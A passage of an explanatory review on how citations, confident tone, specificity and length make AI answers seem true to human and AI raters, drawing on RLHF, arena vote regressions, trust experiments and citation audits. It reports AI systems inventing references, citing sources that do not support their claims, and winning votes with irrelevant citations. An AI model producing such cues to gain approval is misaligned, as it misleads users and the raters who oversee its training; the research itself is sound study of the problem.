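# Surface cues that make AI answers seem true: citations, confident tone, specificity and length

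## What are surface cues, and how is their pull on raters measured?

A surface cue is a feature of an answer that a reader can see without checking whether the answer is true. Examples include citations, a confident tone, exact figures and length. These cues matter because the people and programs that grade AI answers often cannot check whether the answers are true, and developers use those grades to train the next model.

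Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the People's Republic of China was founded. One answer reads "In 1947." Another reads "Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic of China in Beijing on 1 October 1947, at three in the afternoon", with two numbered links at the end. Both are wrong, because the correct year is 1949. The second answer is about ten times as long and has citations, a day, an hour and no hedge (a phrase such as "I am not sure" that signals uncertainty), but none of these features makes its year more accurate. A rater is any person or model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. A rater who does not remember the date and does not open the links has little besides these features to judge by.

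### Who rates answers, and what their choices train

Raters can be people or AI models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes paid workers whom AI companies hire through data vendors, app users who are asked which of two replies is better, and users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unpaid visitors to public comparison sites also rate answers. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a person asks two unnamed models a question and votes for one of the replies. Since about the time of GPT-4, developers have also used AI judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare answers, for much of the rating.

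Developers use these preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert describes it, they first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is one part of post-training, which is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text.

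Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If two answers have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being chosen, and a wider gap moves the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs, which raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

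Training pairs leave out a lot of information. Some early projects let workers mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the reward model still received only the winner. Lambert also points out that the model learns from the rater's choice even when every answer in a comparison is incorrect. If a rater picks the second answer about China, the training pair labels a cited, precise, confident text "chosen" and a bare one "rejected", but doesn't record that both had the year wrong.

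Raters could avoid being swayed by surface cues if they checked the facts, but they mostly don't. Checking a fact takes more work than judging tone, and Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that annotators therefore look for shortcuts. Their agreement figures are consistent with this: crowdworkers agreed closely on whether a response had refused the request (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave readers citations and tracked whether they used the mouse to check them. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one, just under 10%. More than half of the 197 people who saw citations never checked any, and the rest averaged between two and three checks over ten questions.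 These were online volunteers paid two dollars to ask questions of their own choosing, so professional annotators with detailed instructions may well check more.

### When a cue is worth using

Relying on surface cues can be reasonable. Psychologists often describe it with Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person cannot observe the quality that matters (the distal criterion) and infers it from signs they can observe (the proximal cues). *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) applies this model to judgments of truth, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies it to ratings of AI answers. The accuracy of the inference depends on cue validity, which is how well a cue separates true answers from false ones in a given population of answers.

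Suppose that 60 out of 100 answers are correct, and that 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones include citations. Then suppose that the wrong answers come to include citations as often as the correct ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cite 40% of the time: cited | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| Wrong answers cite 40% of the time: uncited | 12 | 24 | 33% |
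| Wrong answers cite 80% of the time: cited | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| Wrong answers cite 80% of the time: uncited | 12 | 8 | 60% |

In the first population, a rater who sees a citation should raise the probability that the answer is correct from 60% to 75%. Correct answers are twice as likely as wrong ones to have a citation, so seeing one doubles the odds from 3:2 to 3:1. A rater who accepts every cited answer and rejects every uncited one will be right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for a rater who accepts everything. Citations also help a rater choose between a correct answer and a wrong one, each drawn at random. A rater who picks the cited answer, and tosses a coin when both or neither have citations, will choose correctly 70% of the time.

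In the second population, cited and uncited answers are both correct 60% of the time, so a citation gives the rater no information about whether an answer is correct. Accepting cited answers and rejecting the others now gives 56 right judgments in 100, compared with 60 for accepting everything. In the paired comparison, the rule does no better than chance. A cited answer looks the same in both populations, so someone who learned to trust citations from encyclopedias and journal articles can't tell from a single AI answer that the habit no longer helps.

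Reber and Unkelbach use a looser standard, counting a cue as reliable if more than half of the statements that have it are true. Their basic calculation assumes that true and false statements are equally likely to have the cue, so the result depends entirely on whether a person has encountered more true statements than false ones. The useless citation in the second population would pass this standard, at 60%, but it has no cue validity in the sense used here because it does not separate correct answers from wrong ones. They also argue that true statements are probably repeated more often than any particular false one, since the pyramid of Cheops, for example, has one true height and many possible false ones. This would give repetition some real validity, though they concede that there is little direct evidence on how often people encounter each kind of statement.

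### Fluency and confidence

Two older lines of research try to explain why cues work on people. The first concerns processing fluency, which is how easy it feels to take something in. The false founding date of 1947 comes from a 1977 study in this literature by Hasher and colleagues, who found that people rated statements, both true and false, as more probably true if they had heard them before. Repetition could work through memory, however, so Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, varied only how easy the statements were to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, in colours unrelated to whether the statements were true. Students judged the statements true more often in blue or red, which stood out clearly, than in green, yellow or light blue. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard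 deviation.

People can also unlearn the association between ease and truth. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which all the easy-to-read statements in a training phase were false. Participants afterwards judged hard-to-read statements true more often, and the reversal also appeared when repetition, rather than colour contrast, made a statement easy to process. So the pull of a cue depends partly on what people have learned to associate with it.

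The second account is the confidence heuristic, which Thomas and McFadyen proposed in 1995 using game theory. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) sets out the theory and tests it. If speakers sound as sure as their knowledge warrants, and speaker and listener want the same outcome, the listener does well to defer to whoever sounds surer. The argument depends on both conditions. A used-car dealer who promises that a car has five good years left may know more than the buyer, but their interests differ, so the buyer has reason to discount the dealer's confident tone.

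Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, arrived at much the same idea from three experiments. In each, college students tended to prefer an overconfident fictional financial adviser to one who was reasonably well calibrated (as sure as his record justified). Feedback limits the effect. In the first study by Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs with an adviser's help, and saw the true weight after each of the first five guesses. They gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who were wrong. In the second study, the feedback was missing or cost money, and confident advisers swayed people whether or not the advisers were accurate. People were also less willing to pay for an adviser's record when the adviser sounded sure. This matters for rating AI answers because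 a cue can discourage the check that would show it to be misleading. The heuristic is not universal, though. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

The heuristic depends on a link between confidence and knowledge, which an AI system can break. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. For one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. The players had already said nitrogen and kept it. But when teams revised an answer because of the confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

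Neither account covers every cue. A citation, if anything, makes a text slightly harder to read, and it seems to work as information about the claim's source. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* separates declarative cues, such as information about a source, from experiential cues, such as how easy a text is to process. Participants in its first experiment relied only on the source's credibility. Adding pictures should have made the statements easier to process, but it did not change how true they seemed.

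### Isolating a single cue

Answers with citations also tend to be longer, and perhaps better. To find the pull of the citation itself, researchers use three designs.

The cleanest method is to vary the cue at random and leave the answer unchanged. Ding and colleagues let 303 people type in any questions they liked, obtained answers from ChatGPT and cut them to three sentences. They randomly assigned whether each participant saw no citations, one or five, and whether the links came from a web search on the answer or from other participants' questions. The assignment did not affect the text of the answers, so a difference in average ratings between the groups should come from the citations. However, the cited answers arrived after a short delay because the web search took time, and Lambert notes that users can take a very fast reply as a sign of a less intelligent model. The delay could therefore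 also have affected the ratings, though it probably explains little of the result.

Tone is harder to change by itself, because changing it means rewriting the answer. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious answers also tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers had to drop the refusals and recheck a sample for real errors before they could draw conclusions about tone.

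A randomised experiment also doesn't show whether relying on a cue is a mistake in ordinary life. Because the experiment assigns the cue at random, the cue doesn't predict whether an answer is true, and participants who rely on it will look gullible even if the habit works elsewhere. For this reason, Reber and Unkelbach object to treating reliance on fluency as a simple error.

The next design takes votes that people have already cast and looks for features that go with winning. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added such features to the Bradley–Terry model:

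P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γz)

Here β(A) is the overall strength of the model that wrote answer A, z is the difference between the two answers on some feature, and the coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For length, they divide the difference by the sum of the two lengths. A gap of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. They also normalise the features so that the coefficients can be compared.

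When two models are equally strong and their answers don't differ on the feature, the formula gives answer A a σ(0), or 50%, chance of winning. If γ is 0.3 and A is one unit ahead on the feature, its chance rises to σ(0.3), or 57%. A two-unit lead raises it to 65%. The same coefficient has a smaller effect when one model is much stronger, so a one-unit lead raises an 80% chance of winning only to 84%. The size of a unit depends on how a study scales its features, so coefficients from different studies are not directly comparable. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted this kind of model to about 12,000 votes on AI systems that search the web, and included citations among the features.

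Regression lets researchers study real questions from real users, at a scale that few experiments reach, but it cannot separate the effect of a cue from the effects of unmeasured factors that vary with it. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes it longer and also more likely to be right. If the regression has no measure of correctness, the coefficient for length will include some of the effect of correctness. The strength terms do not solve this, since they capture only how good each model is overall, and a model may write more and cite more on just those questions where it has found reliable information. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing responses that the same person scored for the same prompt, 29,347 responses in all. This holds the question and the rater fixed, but the responses still differ in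 many ways besides the cue being studied.

Researchers can also compare lay ratings with a better standard, such as expert labels or answers already known to be right or wrong. Only this design shows directly whether raters are wrong. Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful annotations. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, deliberately put errors into answers and asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare them. A gap between lay and expert labels does not by itself show that a cue misled raters, because ignorance or haste could also cause it. The gap has to widen when the cue is present. The standard can also be flawed. Hosking and colleagues acted as the experts in their own study, knew what they were looking for, and admit that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

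Gor and colleagues combined the last two designs, closely following the lens model. They measured 57 features of the explanations that came with AI suggestions, and tested how well each feature predicted whether the AI was correct and whether players would choose that explanation. Two qualities that needed a language model to assess, understanding of the question and coherence of the reasoning, predicted correctness with 76% and 72% accuracy. The presence of quotes (70%), similarity in meaning (66%) and word overlap (63%), which anyone can see at a glance, predicted players' choices. Grounding in specific evidence from the question was the only feature among the leading predictors of both. The data are observational, and an AI teammate that quotes the question may also do other things that players like.

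### Perceived accuracy, trust and preference

These designs can measure different outcomes, and studies often measure one and discuss another. Perceived accuracy is the belief that what an answer states is true. Trust is an attitude towards an answer or its source, which may or may not lead a person to act on the answer. Preference is a choice of one answer over another for any reason, including that it was friendlier or easier to skim.

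Ding and colleagues measured trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and they warn that higher reported trust does not necessarily mean that people rely on a system more. Sah and colleagues asked participants to rate how competent and reliable their adviser was, and separately calculated how far each person's own estimate moved after they heard the advice. They wanted both measures because someone might report disliking an overconfident adviser but still follow the advice. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, which studied people's judgments of whether claims are true, found no evidence for a link between trust and belief.

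Preference ratings track accuracy even less closely. When Hosking and colleagues modelled overall quality scores from the errors that a separate group had marked, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. An overall score can therefore stay high while the facts are wrong. Asking directly about facts does not fully solve the problem, because annotators' general impression of a response affects their factuality rating. As an attention check, the same researchers sometimes showed annotators a response that the model had written for a different request. Annotators rated these responses lower on factuality, even though the responses should have been no less factual than the others and the instructions said to judge factuality in absolute terms.

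Chen and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset that records several of these measures separately for the same 1,396 people. Participants first rated how much they cared about factual answers in general (88.7 out of 100 on average). They then scored each response overall, and afterwards rated how factual their favourite was and how much its factuality had mattered to their choice. The factuality ratings cover only the top-rated responses, so they provide little evidence of how factual the others seemed.

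Votes on a public site are the weakest evidence of whether users believe an answer. Miroyan and colleagues treat the winning answer in Search Arena as the one that suited the user better, not as the correct one. A user may vote for an answer with links because they want further reading, without believing it more than the other answer.

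## Do people trust an answer more when it carries citations?

Members of the public generally trust an answer modestly more when it carries citations. It is less clear how much irrelevant citations raise their trust. Researchers who rate answers about scientific literature, however, seem to raise or lower their ratings depending on whether the citations support the text.

### Adding citations to a fixed answer

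Across the 3,040 ratings in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, answers with no citations averaged 7.73 out of 10 for trust, answers with one averaged 8.10, and answers with five averaged 8.17. Both increases over answers with no citations were statistically significant, but the difference between one citation and five was not. The standard deviation of individual ratings was about 2.3 points, so citations raised average trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

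In a regression that adjusted for age, education, politics and other traits, adding a valid citation (one found by using the answer as a search query) raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citation. Random citations, taken from other people's questions, scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones and only 0.13 points higher than no citation.

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that citations increased trust even when they were random, but they support this with a narrow comparison. They compared uncited answers only with random-citation answers whose links participants had checked. The checked answers averaged 7.55 and the uncited answers 7.73, a difference that was not significant. Suspicious people are more likely to check links, so this comparison is weak evidence about the great majority of answers, which nobody checked. Random-citation answers as a whole scored 0.13 points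 higher than uncited ones, but the group sizes imply a standard error of about 0.1 on that difference, so the true effect could easily be zero.

The gap between valid and random citations is also hard to explain. Citations appeared as bare numerals until a participant checked them, so valid and random citations looked the same in the 90% of cited answers that nobody checked. If the checked answers produced the whole 0.27-point gap, each check of a random link would have had to lower the rating by nearly three points, which does not fit an average of 7.55. Participants who checked a random link did not trust later answers less, either.

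Chance differences between the 110 people who saw valid links and the 87 who saw random ones may therefore explain much of the gap. The regression treats about ten ratings from each person as independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. If each person's ratings correlate at 0.3, the standard errors should be nearly twice as large. The effect of a valid citation would then be barely significant, and the negative effect of a random one would no longer be significant.

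*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides better evidence on bad citations, from a preregistered, randomised experiment with a large sample representative of the US population. On average, participants trusted AI search less than traditional search, but links and citations significantly increased their trust in AI search, even when the links were incorrect or hallucinated.

### Votes on AI search systems

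Miroyan and colleagues ran a regression on the Search Arena votes and found that answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.21). They then tested whether it mattered if the citations supported the text.

This required labels for thousands of citations. The researchers sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request and downloaded more than 20,000 cited web pages, leaving out samples whose links they could not retrieve. Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims and paired every claim with the link cited for it. The model then used the claim and the text of the page to label the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts validated a subset of the results. The researchers counted the citations of each kind in every answer and added these counts to the regression.

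Voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, respectively). Contradicting citations had no significant effect, possibly because there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

"Irrelevant" has a broader meaning here than in the experiment with random links. Miroyan and colleagues inspected these cases and found tangentially related sources, invented connections, and claims that went subtly beyond the cited page. A voter who opened such a link might well see a page on the right topic and be satisfied, and would notice the problem only by comparing the claim with the text.

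Users may prefer answers with more citations partly because those answers are better. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its comparisons when it could use a large amount of search material, and 57.6% with a medium amount. In another test, researchers hid the citations in a search model's answers and compared them with answers from the same model without search. Users had no clear preference overall, but they favoured the search model for factual look-ups, so search had improved those answers even without visible links.

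Longer answers have room for more citations, and they are also more likely to win. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) reanalyzed the same votes with word count and citation count in one model. Both had positive and significant associations with winning across the full dataset, so length alone does not explain the association between citations and winning.

When Yang looked only at the 1,534 decided comparisons in which both answers cited at least one news outlet, length still predicted winning, but citation count was no longer significant. Neither the outlets' political leaning nor their quality ratings were significantly associated with users' choices. Yang suggests that users may not look closely at which sources an answer cites, as long as it cites some. However, the smaller sample probably makes the estimates more than twice as uncertain, so citation count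 could have an effect of the same size as before and still not reach significance.

Search Arena users' preferences depended slightly on which sources an answer cited. Miroyan and colleagues found small positive coefficients for citing technology sites, community platforms and social media, and a small negative one for citing Wikipedia (−0.07). They found that some rejected answers cited Wikipedia articles that were too broad for the question or too old for a request about current events. Some voters may have noticed this from the link or just disliked the answers based on those articles.

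### When researchers do the rating

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. They collected 20,832 votes from researchers, starting with 102 who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. A second expert agreed with the original vote 82% of the time.

For 3,000 of the votes, OpenAI's o4-mini compared each answer's claims about a cited paper with the paper's content. Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the two platforms' categories do not match exactly.

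| Coefficient for | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (combined with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | −0.154 (combined with irrelevant) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |

The effect sizes are not directly comparable, but the effects differ in direction. On SciArena, a one-unit lead in supporting citations raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%, while a one-unit lead in unsupported citations lowers it to 46%. The researchers judging the answers apparently responded to the quality of the citations, or to something closely associated with it.

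Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They also used 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a dataset in which annotators with PhD-level training rated answers to research questions. In both datasets the raters could consult the cited sources. The analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity, which it measures with Shannon entropy:

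diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0, and an answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. Citing each of those four papers twice doubles the number of citations but leaves the diversity at 2.

On SciArena, widening the diversity gap between two answers by one standard deviation raised the more diverse answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. Widening the gap in citation count by the same amount lowered the chance for the answer with more citations by 3.5 points. The effects on ResearchQA were larger, with a gain of 11.7 points for diversity and a loss of 6.5 for citation count, but these estimates are much less certain. The range for citation count runs from almost zero to a loss of 13 points.

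The regression holds diversity, length and content constant, so a higher citation count largely means citing the same papers again. The result therefore doesn't show that experts dislike citations. The difference between new and repeated sources may also explain why Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive coefficient for citation count in votes from the same platform. Their analysis did not separate additional sources, which researchers seem to like, from repeated ones, which they seem to find tiresome.

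### Four AI judges on the same answers

Hou and colleagues also showed these pairs to four AI judges that could not open the sources. Three were general-purpose models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), and the fourth, Skywork, was trained specifically to judge answers. On SciArena, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points. A higher citation count made Skywork 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer and Llama 2.1 points less likely, but had no significant effect on Gemma or Qwen.

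Some ResearchQA answers have a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. Human raters penalised these mismatches by 10.1 points per standard deviation, but none of the four AI judges penalised them significantly. The judges' lack of access to the sources can't explain this, because a reader can find a mismatch by comparing the answer's text with its reference list.

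In another experiment, Hou and colleagues changed only the reference list of one answer in each pair. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong page, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges. Incorrect past years reduced the preference more than future years did, even though a future publication date is plainly impossible. One possible reason is that a random past year makes a source look outdated. The judges reacted to how the references looked, but not in proportion to how obvious or serious the fault was.

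### Do sources stop people from following wrong answers?

Higher trust would do less harm if citations also helped people catch mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using 308 participants and 12 factual questions that most people in a pilot study answered incorrectly. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (about 48% do). Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The table gives the share of participants who ended up agreeing with Theta.

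| Theta's answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Correct, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to follow correct answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. But more than two-thirds of participants still agreed with the wrong answers that had sources.

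Adding sources made Theta's wrong answers look better justified, even though fewer people followed those answers. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources raised ratings of how well the response justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, and participants' confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.9 to 5.4. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, their result would have looked much like the increase in trust that Ding and colleagues reported.

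This benefit depended on the quality of the links. The researchers took them from Perplexity and found them all real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could have the opposite effect by making an answer look trustworthy without helping anyone check it. AI systems often cite pages that don't support their claims.

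Although the links were useful, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one, and participants clicked on at least one source in only 25.8% of the tasks that offered any. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right more often, but still only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw sources and didn't click, and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

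How often people check sources depends heavily on the setting. Participants in the trust experiment only had to rate answers to their own questions, whereas Theta's users had to settle on an answer, and a link might help them do it. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they clicked on sources at a rate of 63.8%, though being observed may have made them more diligent. The number of links matters too. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single citation. However, a mouse is also more likely to pass over a citation by accident when there are five of them.

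Some of Theta's users treated the mere presence of sources as a sign of quality. In written comments, several said that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources. Another 45 used the links as evidence and changed their answer because the linked pages contradicted it.

### Why do the results differ?

Expertise is the most natural explanation for the contrast between Search Arena and SciArena. A researcher may recognise a cited paper and know, without opening it, that it does not support the answer. General education does not provide this knowledge, and it did not predict trust in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. However, nobody has yet shown experts and laypeople the same answers while varying the quality of the citations, and the two platforms differ in much more than their users. Hou and colleagues add that even experts sometimes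 use shortcuts to judge citations.

Access to the sources alone can't explain the contrast, because voters on both platforms could look at them. The contrast may depend on whether they took the time to do so. Theta's users spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked on a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not. Trained researchers may well have read more carefully than casual visitors to a public site, but this is a guess, because neither platform's analysis relates reading time to the votes.

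The kind of question seems less likely to explain the difference between Search Arena and SciArena. On Search Arena, the effect of citation count was largest for requests for analysis and not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging. SciArena's questions mostly ask for explanations of concepts, the state of a field or its open problems, which are closer to analysis than to guidance. If the kind of question explained the difference, SciArena's voters should have strongly favored answers with many citations, but they did not.

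Longer answers tend to have more citations, which explains only part of the disagreement about counts. Yang found that citation count still mattered across Search Arena after adjusting for length. Length also does not obviously explain why researchers penalised unsupported citations, since a longer answer has room for more supported and unsupported citations alike.

The two platforms also differ in how their models get sources. SciArena gives both models the same 30 passages from the literature, so a model that cites more has not found more material. The systems on Search Arena do their own searching, so a longer list of sources can be a sign of a more thorough search. Citation count may therefore be some evidence of an answer's quality on Search Arena but not on SciArena. It could be reasonable for Search Arena's voters to favour answers with more citations, but this would not justify giving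 irrelevant citations nearly as much credit as supporting ones.

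## How often do the citations in AI answers fail to support the claims?

In recent audits, about a tenth to well over half of citations or claims lacked support, depending on the system and how researchers counted. Citations can fail in different ways. For example, an answer that says the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 might cite a fabricated history book. It might cite a real encyclopedia article that gives the year as 1949 and so does not support the claim. Or it might cite a blog that also gives the wrong year, in which case checking the source would make a reader more confident in the error.

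Nearly all answers from AI search have a citation, so the presence of one does little to separate true answers from false ones. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, collected 112,000 answers from ten search assistants, and 93% had at least one citation. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied 7,583 of the summaries that Google shows with its search results, and all of them cited something. Any useful signal therefore has to come from the cited sources.

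### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives rules for calculating both. Suppose an answer about the Eiffel Tower makes four claims and has five citations, A to E.

| Claim | Citations | What the sources contain |
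|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889. | A, B | A gives the date; B describes a nearby hotel |
| It is 330 metres tall and made of wrought iron. | C, D | C gives only the height; D gives only the material |
| Gustave Eiffel drew the first design. | E | E credits two engineers at his company |
| About six million people visit it each year. | None | |

Citation A supports its claim, while B and E do not. C and D each cover half of the same claim. Under the rules, partial citations count if together they cover the whole claim and no single citation does so alone. A, C and D therefore count, so precision is three out of five, or 60%. Only the first two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 50%.

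Neither score measures whether the claims are true. The number of visitors is about right, but it lowers recall because it has no citation. If A were an unreliable page that gave the opening year as 1899, and the answer repeated that year, both scores would stay the same.

### The 2023 audit of search engines

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of four AI systems that searched the web, and trained crowdworkers checked the citations in the answers. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

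| System | Precision | Recall | Rated usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Systems with more precise citations tended to be rated less useful, with a correlation of −0.96, but this figure comes from only four systems whose ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. The researchers attribute the pattern to copying, because sentences that stay close to a source are easy to support but may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. The result therefore doesn't show that raters dislike well-supported claims. However, the usefulness ratings didn't reveal that YouChat, which scored highest, had the worst citations.

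### Works that do not exist

Requests for reference lists produce some of the highest rates of fabrication. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for batches of 10 to 30 references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of references that matched no known work ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Web search made no consistent difference. References with recent dates were the least reliable, with 99% of those dated 2025 invalid, compared with 28% of those dated 2000.

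*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models without web search and found fabrication rates from 11% to 57%. Every model fabricated more when the prompt requested recent works than foundational ones. Both studies asked for references in bulk, which most people don't do when they use a chatbot, and Xu, Qiu and colleagues caution that their rates are not estimates of everyday use.

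Fabrication is less common in legal drafting, but it has not fallen steadily with newer models. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 prompts for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the name and reference number belonged to different cases. The fabrication rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.23% for a mid-2024 GPT-4o model and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Their main description of the experiment does not mention web search. These rates cannot show whether post-training causes models to invent citations.

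AI systems that search the web still give some links to pages that probably never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it. Across ten systems, 3% to 13% of links were invented by this test. The rate was 10.7% for deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, and 4.8% for ordinary search assistants.

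However, the study included only two such agents. Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's rate was 3.5%, lower than the rates of most of the ordinary assistants. The archive also lacks some real pages, and a made-up address may have been given for a real article that exists at a different address.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

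In law, citing a real rule for the wrong point can be far more common than inventing one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) questioned 15 models that had no web access. An AI judge classified 5,140 of the legal norms the models cited, such as statutes and rulings, as correct (53.2%), real but wrong for the claim (45.2%) or non-existent (1.6%). Someone who checked only whether each norm existed would have accepted 98.4% of the citations, nearly half of which were wrong for the claim.

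GPT-5.4 cited the correct norm 90.3% of the time, but Nvidia's Nemotron 49B did so only 23.1% of the time. A citation that looks the same is therefore much better evidence when it comes from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, including its own, but a comparison with human scores suggests that it graded its own more harshly than those of other models.

A model can misreport its sources even when web search gives it their text. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents with web search. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed a fact check. This gap matters because voters in Search Arena favoured irrelevant citations almost as strongly as supporting ones.

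More searching made the citations worse. GPT-5.4 passed the fact check 79% of the time when it could make two tool calls (searches or similar actions) and 17% of the time when it could make 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. The links stayed on topic, so a quick glance at the page would not have exposed the problem. The method may exaggerate the failures, though, because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not be meant to cover.

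Google's AI Overviews, which draw on web search, did better. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery checked 98,020 claims from March and April 2026 and found 11.0% unsupported. For 4.1% of claims, the sources contradicted the claim or each other, and for 7.0% they did not address it. The test was lenient in that a claim passed if any page cited in the Overview supported it, but the researchers left out social media pages, so claims that rested on those pages could count as unsupported.

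### Claims that rest on unsuitable sources

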